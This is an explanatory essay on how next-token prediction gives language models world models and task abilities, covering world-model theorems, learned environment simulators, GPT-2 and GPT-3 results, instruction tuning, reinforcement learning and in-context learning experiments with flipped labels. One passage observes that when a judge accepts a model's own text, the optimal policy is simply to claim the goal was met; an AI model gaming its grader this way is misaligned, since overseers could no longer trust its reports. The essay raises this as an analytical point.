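The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A model that gets all these conditional probabilities exactly right also gets the distribution of whole texts right, including texts that record long plans. But small errors can compound. If each of 50 steps independently goes right 99% of the time, all 50 go right only about 61% of the time. We therefore can't infer from the training loss alone how well a model handles long sequences of steps, and have to measure it directly.

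### Goals about the world and goals about text

Theorem 1 assumes a fully observed environment, but a tool-using model sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that his version of the theorem for stochastic agents still holds when the agent's observations are ambiguous or contain no information.

This is surprising because it covers a robot that can't see anything. If the robot moves and presses buttons at random, it will eventually press reset on a jammed belt, because the environment is finite and communicating. Each time it does, the belt starts with probability 0.3, so its best chance of getting more than three successes in ten is the same as that of a robot that can see. The robot needs knowledge only for its first choice, between the green and red buttons, which depends on roughly how reliable the reset is. Because it can't see, it may achieve its goal without ever finding out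 that it has.

Cifuentes notes that moving at random is optimal only because the goals have no time limit, and that the result might not hold if delay were a disadvantage. Delay is nearly always a disadvantage for a language model, because every step uses tokens.

The more important limitation is that the goals in this result refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if they refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, if the robot always receives the same observation, the transition probabilities don't affect what it will observe, so it doesn't need to know any of them. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover in less extreme cases.

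Suppose the belt has a display that always reads "running" when the belt is running, but also reads "running" 10% of the time when it is jammed. A reset works 30% of the time, so after a reset the display reads "running" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. An agent whose goals concern only the display needs to know this number but not how often the reset works, because a reset that worked 37% of the time with a perfect display would give the same probability.

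A goal judged by text alone is about observations. If the judge looks at replies from tools, a competent agent needs a model of those replies, which is a good model of the world only to the extent that the replies are accurate and detailed. If the judge also accepts the model's own claim that the belt is running, the best policy is to write that claim, which requires no knowledge of belts. Applying the theorem to a tool-using model therefore requires checking the belt itself, or at least knowing how reliably the text reflects its condition.

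### Learning transitions from records

A text predictor can acquire a world model more directly, without goals. Zhu considers a record in which observations and actions alternate in one string. The same next-token loss applies to both, so the model learns a policy from predicting the actions and learns what tends to follow an action from predicting the observations. If 300 of 1,000 recorded resets freed the belt, the prediction with the lowest loss is that the next reset will work with probability 0.3. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can read that number directly, without a series of either-or goals. The people in the records also need not have been skilled, since a thousand random presses would work just as well.

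The order of the record matters because, as Zhu explains, the model learns to infer the action from the outcome if the outcome comes first. Ordinary prose often has this order, as in "The belt started after she pressed reset". The records can also be a biased sample. If technicians pressed reset only on minor jams, the model could learn the success rate for minor jams and apply it to all jams.

Li and colleagues tested this route in five text environments. They collected records of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acting in each one: 40,000 episodes for each of three structured environments and 70,000 for WebShop. For the fifth, StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing samples of single calls to software tools. They then trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response. For comparison, they prompted several existing assistants to do the same, with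 and without three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task had been completed:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
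| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The exact-match rule counts a response as wrong even if it only words the right answer differently. Responses on StableToolBench, for example, can be worded in many ways, and the trained Qwen model scored 79% there on a measure of word overlap.

These results are good evidence that next-token prediction on records of actions and outcomes can train a base model to predict how an environment responds. They do not show how well a base model can do this after ordinary pretraining alone, because all the prompted models had been post-trained as assistants. The two highest scores also come from environments where Li and colleagues gave the model a full description of the initial state, including things an agent would not see. The structured environments mostly follow fixed rules, so an exact match there does not show that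 a model would assign the right probability to an unreliable button working.

Li and colleagues also checked whether errors built up over many steps. They let various AI agents act inside the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. With the Qwen model, the replayed actions succeeded on average 96% as often as the agents did when they worked directly in ALFWorld. The figure was 91% in SciWorld and 92% in TextWorld, but only 67% in WebShop, where the model had trouble simulating the varied search results. When they started the simulation from real search results, the WebShop figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

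A world model learned this way can help an agent achieve goals. In WebShop, Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. With up to fifty checks, it was 25.6%, possibly because repeated checks put the agent in situations unlike those in the records.

The accuracy of the simulation also depended on which agents the training records came from. A weak agent does things that a strong one rarely tries, so records of GPT-4o contain few examples of the results of those actions. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with one trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. They tested both with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that was not among the four. Its success rate on replay was 49% of its real success rate with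 the first model and 81% with the second.

That gain is small in absolute terms because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded. Its success rate on replay rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, compared with 12.6% in the real environment. Across the four agents absent from the mixed records, the average success rate on replay hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%, and for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 51.8% to 45.6%. It makes sense that a predictor would be less reliable about transitions that are rare in its records, but this comparison is only weak evidence that mixing agents solves the problem.

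## Why would training on next-token prediction teach a model many tasks?

Radford and colleagues argued in 2019 that predicting web pages would teach a language model to translate and summarise, even though nobody writes the pages for that purpose. Li and colleagues' models, by contrast, could predict how an online shop responds because the researchers had collected tens of thousands of records of agents using it. The 2019 argument is an influential explanation of why base models can do so many things when prompted, and it also suggests which of them they will do badly.

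### Writing the task as text

At the time, researchers usually built a separate system for each task, and Radford and colleagues suspected that this was why the systems generalised poorly. Training one system on many tasks was the obvious remedy, but each task needed its own data. The two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and a training objective. Each combination is only one example for a system that should generalise to new tasks, and machine learning systems generally need hundreds or thousands of examples. Radford and colleagues doubted that people could create datasets fast enough.

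In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained one network on ten tasks, casting each as question answering. Each training example has a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is an English sentence and the answer is its German translation. The network had no parts reserved for particular tasks, so it had to infer the task from the text.

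They trained the same network on each task separately and then on all ten together. Some of the scores, all out of 100 but on different measures:

| Task | Trained on this task alone | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| English to German translation | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Summarising news articles | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 62.0 |
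| Extracting kinds of facts not seen in training | 15.6 | 28.0 |

Joint training lowered the score on eight of the ten tasks, sometimes by a lot. The tasks may have competed for the network's capacity, or the network may have had less training on each one. But the score for extracting unfamiliar kinds of facts nearly doubled, so training on some tasks can also help with others.

Radford and colleagues took from this work the idea that a single string can hold the task, the input and the output, so an ordinary language model can estimate p(output | input, task).

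### The shared minimum

McCann and colleagues scored their network only on the answer, while language-model training scores the prediction of every token, including those in the question. Radford and colleagues argue that a model that predicts every token as well as possible would also be optimal when scored only on the answer.

To see why, take a string made of a task t, an input x and an output y. The language-modelling loss for the whole string splits into two parts:

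−log p(t, x, y) = −log p(t, x) − log p(y | t, x)

The second part is the supervised loss. Averaged over the data, it is lowest when the model assigns each possible output its true probability given the task and input. The first part is lowest when the model assigns each task and input its true probability. A model that can represent any distribution can do both at once, so the model with the lowest total loss also has the lowest supervised loss. (The reverse isn't true, since a model trained only on answers need not be able to predict questions.)

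The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to tasks that the data demonstrate. If no text in the data begins with a certain task and input, the model's prediction of the output there has no effect on the loss, so a model that writes nonsense there is as close to the minimum as one that does the task perfectly. The data probably don't demonstrate the maintenance robot's goals. Many web pages discuss jammed machinery, but presumably very few offer a choice between a green button with at most three successes in ten and a red button with more than three. A base model might choose correctly because of what it learned from other text, but the shared minimum does not guarantee that it will.

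Even on a task that appears in the training data, a model that minimizes the training loss makes mistakes as often as the people in the data did, as with the chess blunders described earlier.

The argument also assumes a model with unlimited capacity. Radford and colleagues raise the related question of whether training can get close to the minimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments on strings that stated the task explicitly, sufficiently large language models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

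For a finite model, even perfect training would not be enough. About 10 megabytes of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text were in French, which is 0.025%. Suppose (the remaining numbers are invented) that a network has room for one more skill and could learn either French or the punctuation of recipes:

| | French | Recipe punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | 0.025% | 1% |
| Probability of the right token rises by a factor of | 20 | 1.1 |
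| Loss on that text falls by | 3.0 | 0.095 |
| Average loss over all text falls by | 0.00075 | 0.00095 |

The network with the lowest overall loss for its size is slightly better at punctuating recipes but knows no French, so its translation loss is far above the minimum.

Real networks don't store skills in separate compartments, so the choice is rarely this stark, but training still pushes them in the same direction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists among the limitations of its own approach that the training objective "weights every token equally", regardless of which tokens are important to predict.

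### What GPT-2 learned

To get text with many demonstrations of tasks, Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million web pages from Reddit links that had received at least 3 karma (Reddit's points for popular posts). They removed Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it. They also filtered out non-English pages, but some French remained inside English pages, often with a translation. One page quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Another gives a French question, its English meaning and then a word-for-word translation.

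GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test that compares a system's answers with human ones, when given a passage, a conversation about it and the cue "A:". People score about 89. Three of the four baseline systems did no better than GPT-2, although they had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs from the test's dataset. Some of GPT-2's success came from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

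GPT-2 did worse at summarising. Even with the "TL;DR:" cue, it scored only 21.4, barely better than three random sentences from the article. Copying the first three sentences scored 31.6.

GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English to French on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Word-by-word substitution using an automatically built bilingual dictionary did slightly better. From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, beating several earlier systems trained without translated sentence pairs, though the best of these scored 33.5. This gap between the two directions would be expected if a model's ability in a language depends on how often that language appears in its training text. GPT-2 could draw on nearly all its training text to write English, but only on the 10 megabytes of French to write French.

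OpenAI reported a similar pattern in free writing. About half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do poorly on technical or obscure ones. This was an informal impression, and obscure subjects may also be harder to write about.

In the LAMBADA test, the prompt leaves out part of the task. The model must supply the last word of a passage's final sentence, but the prompt doesn't indicate that the sentence has to end with that word. Most of GPT-2's errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Blocking words that rarely end a sentence raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%.

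### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The training method was nearly the same. On the tests that both papers report, using worked examples in the prompt where GPT-2 had them:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA, no worked examples | 55 | 81.5 |
| English to French | 5 | 32.6 |
| French to English | 11.5 | 39.2 |
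| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 4.1% | 29.9% |

Later models have far surpassed these scores. The scores were important because they tested the 2019 argument, which implies that a larger model trained on more varied text should do better at tasks nobody trained it for. Brown and colleagues found this improvement on nearly everything they measured.

We can't attribute the improvement to size alone, because the training data also changed. OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 to English because of concerns about its limited capacity. It relaxed the restriction for the much larger GPT-3, and about 7% of the words in that model's training text were in other languages. GPT-3 was still better at translating into English than out of it, scoring 39.5 from Romanian to English and 21.0 from English to Romanian. Brown and colleagues think this may partly be due to a tokenizer designed for English.

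Brown and colleagues also checked whether the tests had appeared in GPT-3's training data. For three of the reading comprehension tests, over 90% of the examples overlapped with that data. But in every overlap they inspected by hand, the data contained the passage without the questions and answers. This suggests that GPT-3 had not memorised the answers, though training on the passages did give it an advantage.

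Some tasks barely improved. When GPT-3 had to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing, even with 32 examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model that reads only from left to right is bad at comparing two pieces of text. They also leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it learned during training.

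### Training on tasks directly

If a model learns tasks by accident in pretraining, then training it on tasks deliberately should work at least as well. Two groups tried this in similar ways in 2021. Each trained a pretrained model further on dozens of existing datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested it on types of task left out of that training.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve types of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. To test FLAN on one type, they left every dataset of that type out of the fine-tuning. With the best available wording of each instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples.

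They also varied the number of task types in the extra training from one to seven. Average performance on three other types rose with nearly every addition and was still rising at seven. Only sentiment analysis added little. Each new type also brought more datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more training material.

When Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same inputs and outputs but left out the instructions, or replaced them with the dataset's name, it did substantially worse on new types of task. FLAN therefore seems to have learned something about how instructions relate to tasks, not only the tasks themselves.

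In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) asked whether explicit training on many tasks could directly produce the ability to do new ones, which Radford and colleagues had attributed to implicit learning during pretraining. They also questioned how accidental the learning in pretraining is, since many websites consist of trivia questions followed by answers, just as a supervised trivia dataset would. They suspected that such material accounts for much of what base models can do.

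The model, T0, had 11 billion parameters and was about 16 times smaller than GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it hadn't been trained on. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55 raised the median score on all five datasets used for this comparison, but didn't consistently make T0 less sensitive to prompt wording. Training with an average of 5.7 prompt wordings per dataset instead of one reduced the spread of scores across wordings on 7 of 11 datasets.

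GPT-3's sensitivity to wording was a serious weakness. Sanh and colleagues gave it ten versions of a prompt asking whether one sentence implies another. It was right 58.8% of the time with the version that Brown and colleagues had used, but its median accuracy with the other nine was 53%, roughly what guessing would give. All ten versions meant the same thing, so the behaviour of a model like this depends on the wording as well as the goal.

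The two studies disagree about small models. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the extra training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. Sanh and colleagues found improvements in a model with only 3 billion parameters, and suggest that their more varied prompts and different pretraining explain the difference. Their model, T0, first learned to fill in missing pieces of text and only later to predict the next token, so it is a less direct test of what a model can learn from next-token prediction.

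### Does later training add abilities or bring them out?

FLAN and T0 may have succeeded because later training gave the base models abilities they lacked, or because the models already had abilities that prompts had failed to reach. Some of the evidence from FLAN favours the second explanation. Its extra training used about 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection. It seems unlikely that so little text taught the model much about language or the world. The extra training also did little for tasks that already resembled ordinary text prediction. On seven tasks about common sense or what a pronoun refers to, many of which only required completing a sentence, FLAN beat its base model on three.

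Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to get assistant-like behaviour without extra training. They placed a written description of the desired behaviour and as few as three worked examples before each request. With strong base models such as Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, this gave better responses by their measures than the post-trained versions did. The same three examples came before every request, so they can't have taught the model how to do each task and could only show it what kind of document it was in.

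That is good evidence that much of an assistant's manner and general knowledge comes from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about difficult multi-step problems, which require more than a helpful style.

For those problems, the dispute has centred on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training did not give models new reasoning abilities, because their base models already sometimes produced the same lines of reasoning. As training went on, the range of problems that a model could solve at all often shrank. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

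This is compatible with large improvements on ordinary tests. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

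This kind of training plausibly depends on the base model because a model that never solves a problem can't learn from its attempts. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which scores each answer relative to others sampled in the same batch. If every answer to a problem is wrong, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from them. In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16% chance. According to the same paper, rewards are especially rare when a model has had no exposure to a field or style of reasoning.

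But a model that first learns to solve easier problems may start to succeed occasionally at harder ones, and can then improve at those. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. Both could be right, since Yue and colleagues criticise the methods in use when they wrote and do not claim that reinforcement learning could never add anything.

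The disagreement is also partly about what it means for an ability to be "already there". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, any base model would solve every problem that has a written solution, and so would a model that outputs random letters. The claim that training only brings out existing abilities therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and whether it is true may depend on that limit.

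The world-model theorems set a much stricter limit because the agent gets only one attempt at each goal. If a perfect agent would always succeed and a base model succeeds 2% of the time, the model's failure rate δ is 0.98. Cifuentes's version of the theorem, which covers agents that choose at random, requires δ below one half. Reinforcement learning that raised the success rate to 90% would lower δ for that goal to 0.1, even if it added no new reasoning. So a post-trained model may meet the standard when its base model does not.

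On the elicitation view, though, such a model would still be indirect evidence about the base model. If it met the standard and training had only made existing behaviour more reliable, then the base model's weights probably already contained most of the information about transitions, even though the base model's choices did not show it.

### The role of the data

The variety of tasks a model learns from next-token prediction comes from its training data rather than from the loss. If we trained GPT-2's network with the same loss on only chess records, it would learn to predict chess moves but would not be able to translate French. OpenAI explains that predicting the next word involved so many different tasks because GPT-2's dataset was diverse. The loss made it possible to use that diversity without anyone labelling the tasks.

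A base model's range of goals therefore depends on what people happened to write and how often. Web text covers an enormous number of tasks, but a million translations and summaries would not teach a model how often a machine's reset button frees a stuck belt.

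## Does a prompt pick out a task the model already knows or teach it a new one?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognises tasks that it met in training. If prompts only select among tasks in the training data, they can't give a model goals beyond those tasks, but the range of goals could be much wider if examples can also teach a new rule.

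### Inferring the task

The best-known theory that a prompt picks out a task the model already knows comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish".

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" suggests that each training document has a hidden "concept". In a short biography, for instance, a nationality usually follows the name and an occupation follows the nationality. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it can work out the concept from the opening. It can then work out the concept shared by the examples in a prompt, even though nobody trained it to learn from examples.

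An ideal predictor would consider every task that could have produced the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks in the training distribution. By Bayes's rule, p(task | prompt) is proportional to the task's prior (how common it was in training) times the probability of the prompt under that task. Any model that predicts the training distribution perfectly will give the same answers as the formula, even if it doesn't contain a list of tasks or carry out the sum.

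As an example with invented numbers, suppose the only two tasks are naming a country's capital, with a prior of 0.7, and naming its largest city, with a prior of 0.3. Where the two answers differ, each task assigns a probability of 0.95 to its own answer and 0.05 to the other.

| Examples in the prompt | Capital | Largest city | Probability of "Istanbul" after "Turkey →" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
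| France → Paris | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| The same, and Australia → Sydney | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| The same, and Canada → Toronto | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Paris is both the capital of France and its largest city, so that example leaves the odds unchanged. Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital, so that example raises the probability of the largest-city task from 0.3 to about 0.89 (0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, against 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035). A heading such as "Largest cities" would have a similar effect, so the formula also covers prompts that state the task in words.

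Suppose the user wants each country's third-largest city, and the training distribution gives that task a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the task's probability stays at zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains. The predictor will keep dividing probability between capitals and largest cities, although neither explains the examples.

A prompt can pick out a task much more easily if the task is merely rare. If the task's prior probability is one in a million, and each example is 19 times as probable under that task as under the others, five examples are enough to make it the most probable task.

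### A theorem and some artificial text

Prompts don't look like training documents, which is a problem for this theory. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so even a perfect predictor would assign the prompt a low probability, and the transitions between examples might lead it to infer the wrong task. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor can still identify the right task under certain conditions.

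In their model, a random draw picks a concept for each document. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of n independent examples from one concept, θ*, each k tokens long, with a separator between them. The predictor can tell θ* apart from another concept θ if

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

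The left side adds up the average evidence that each token in an example gives against θ, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The right side bounds the misleading evidence that can come from the start of an example and the separator. If the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as n grows.

Suppose each example supplies 1.2 units of evidence against a wrong concept and the join cancels at most 0.5. The odds on the wrong concept then fall by a factor of at least e^0.7, or about two, with each typical example, and by a factor of about a thousand after ten. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence but still only one join. If the inequality fails for some concept, that concept must be so similar to the right one that confusing the two adds little error. Xie and colleagues show that this extra error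 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that the separator doesn't strongly favour a wrong concept, and that θ* is one of the training concepts. The last assumption rules out new tasks, so the theorem only describes how a prompt selects a task the model already knows.

Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on their artificial text dataset, GINC, which has five concepts and about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 ten-token examples in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) chose the right answer 60% of the time. A 12-layer transformer scored 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, although those two had the same loss on held-out documents. The loss may not reflect this difference because documents that look like prompts are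 very improbable in the training distribution. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 96%, so the ability does not depend on the transformer design.

They also changed the training data to see what the ability depended on. When they trained a transformer on only one concept, adding examples to the prompt didn't help. Training on random transitions also failed, even though the model saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The ability apparently depends on training documents having a shared structure that the model has to infer. A model trained on five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones, as the theory predicts for tasks with a prior of zero.

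Five concepts is very few, and experiments that vary the number of training tasks give more complicated results. Xie and colleagues also suggest a possible exception, in which a model that has learned general operations such as copying or reordering applies them to content it never saw them combined with. Whether a task has a prior of zero therefore depends partly on what we count as one task.

### How many examples does recognition take?

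Xie and colleagues' main theorem assumes infinitely many examples, but real prompts often contain only a few. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a result for finite prompts. Their result also covers models that have learned the training distribution imperfectly, and mixtures of tasks other than hidden Markov models.

Their result assumes that every task has a prior probability above some minimum. The number of examples needed depends only logarithmically on this minimum, so a much rarer task needs only a few more examples, as in the one-in-a-million case. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, and leave open the question of tasks outside the training distribution.

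Wies and colleagues' proof that the prompt reveals the task still works if someone randomly flips the labels in the examples, because their theorem requires tasks to differ by more than a single output token could show. They assume that every token always has a probability of at least c₂, so one token can supply at most log(1/c₂) of evidence on average. The theorem requires more than log(1/(c₁c₂)), which is at least as large as log(1/c₂) because c₁ is at most 1. It can therefore cover film reviews and news stories, whose inputs look different. If each answer is one token, it can't cover the capital and largest-city tasks in the example above, where "Sydney" was the only clue to the largest-city task.

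This limits what we can conclude about goals from the result. The world-model theorems require many goals in one environment. If prompts convey those goals through examples rather than words, the goals may be like naming a country's capital and naming its largest city, which have the same inputs but different right answers.

A more recent paper has a bolder title. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied models that predict numbers. To make each training prompt, they choose a family of functions, such as straight lines, then a function from that family, and then some noisy points on it. The average squared error of any predictor splits into two parts:

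error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is how far the model's predictions are from those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and it shrinks with more and longer training prompts. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has after seeing the examples. Wakayama and Suzuki show that this uncertainty is at most the inherent difficulty of the right task family plus a term for not knowing which family is right, which shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiments, a GPT-2-style transformer trained on two families came close, after a few examples, to an ideal predictor that was given the right family.

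"Selection" in this theory includes much of what people would normally call learning. The line y = 3.7x + 1.2 may never have occurred in training, but if the prior covers all slopes and intercepts in some range, a Bayesian predictor can infer the line from a few points. Wakayama and Suzuki similarly suggest that short prompts mainly test whether a model can identify the family of tasks, while long ones test how well it learns within that family. So a model that only selects could still do many new things, if training gave it broad families rather than a list of separate tasks.

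The paper doesn't show that language models work this way. The split into two kinds of error is an identity that holds for any bounded predictor, Bayesian or not. The limit on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, and the test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks.

Real networks may also depart from the ideal in useful ways. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained small transformers on prompts that began with 20 related datasets, from which the model could infer the prior for the new task. In one experiment, the average of the coefficients to be estimated lay between −8 and 8 during training. When the test average lay outside that range and the prompt had few data points, the transformer beat a standard Bayesian method that ruled out such values. Zhu, Oermann and Cho conjecture that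 the network extrapolated, which a predictor that gives those values zero prior probability can't do. The model was small and the regression problems were synthetic, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

### Tests with wrong labels

Researchers have tested whether language models learn from their examples by tampering with the labels. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative:

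| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the rule from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Answers correctly | Guesses |
| Flipped ("positive" for bad reviews) | Answers correctly | Gives flipped answers |
| Arbitrary ("foo" and "bar") | Guesses | Answers correctly with the new labels |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

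Random labels are still right about half the time when there are two options, so Min and colleagues also tried examples with only wrong labels. In three of the four combinations of model and task type that they highlight, the wrong labels preserved between 92% and 100% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter base model) on classification, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

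Other parts of the prompt mattered more. In most setups, replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by another 5 to 16 when the model predicted the label from the input, as usual. These results fit the selection theory well, since the kind of text and the set of possible labels are usually enough to show what the task is.

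However, they tested the largest model, GPT-3, on only six of the 26 datasets, and size turns out to matter. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared correct, random and arbitrary labels in the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. They used base versions of GPT-3, which makes their results especially relevant here. For arbitrary labels, they used numbers, letters or symbols, and randomly reassigned them to classes for every prompt.

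Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure what they call task recognition, and accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing with eight examples. They used arbitrary labels to measure what they call task learning, and here small models did poorly and accuracy rose steeply with size. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones, although LLaMA-65B did not.

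The models often learned little in these experiments. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones needs to learn only which group is labeled 0 and which 1, a single bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the examples back to a concept from pretraining. Increasing model size also helped less on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence implies another.

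Flipped labels are a tougher test because the examples contradict what the model has already learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues scored models against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0% and one that ignored them would score as usual. Flipping every label reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the accuracy of the GPT-3 base models did not fall below chance.

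Text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, so it is weak evidence about base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Google's PaLM is better evidence because it comes in base and instruction-tuned versions of the same sizes. The base versions scored as low as 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so at least one large base model could follow examples that contradicted its training. The instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never scored below 50%. But instruction tuning helped with arbitrary labels, where the 8-billion-parameter version beat its base model by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning seems to make models better at learning new labels but also more likely to keep the usual meanings of familiar ones.

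Confidence can show effects that accuracy misses. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability models gave to the correct label for every number of examples that fit in the prompt. The largest model in their study, LLaMa-2-70B, did worse on all nine tasks when the examples had random labels. On film reviews, this was equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct label by about 0.6. The factor was about 0.96, a much smaller drop, on deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed much of this effect because they measured only accuracy, stopped at 16 examples, and used mostly smaller models.

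Their most convincing evidence of learning is a task that cannot have been in the training data. They gave models labelled examples of private messages between two of the authors and asked them to identify who wrote other messages. All but one of the models did better than chance, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with size. The training data surely covered author identification in general, but not these two people's writing styles. The model therefore has to find a new distinction, which is more than a change of labels. The result is still compatible with the Bayesian account if, as with the straight lines, training supplied the family of tasks and the prompt supplied the particular case.

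The flipped-label results are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. Kossen and colleagues found that models could predict flipped labels better than chance, but with much less confidence than normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as examples were added. An ideal Bayesian predictor with even a tiny prior on the flipped task would become steadily more certain of it, and one with a prior of zero would never adopt it. The models learned the flipped task only partly, so the Bayesian formula at best approximates their behaviour.

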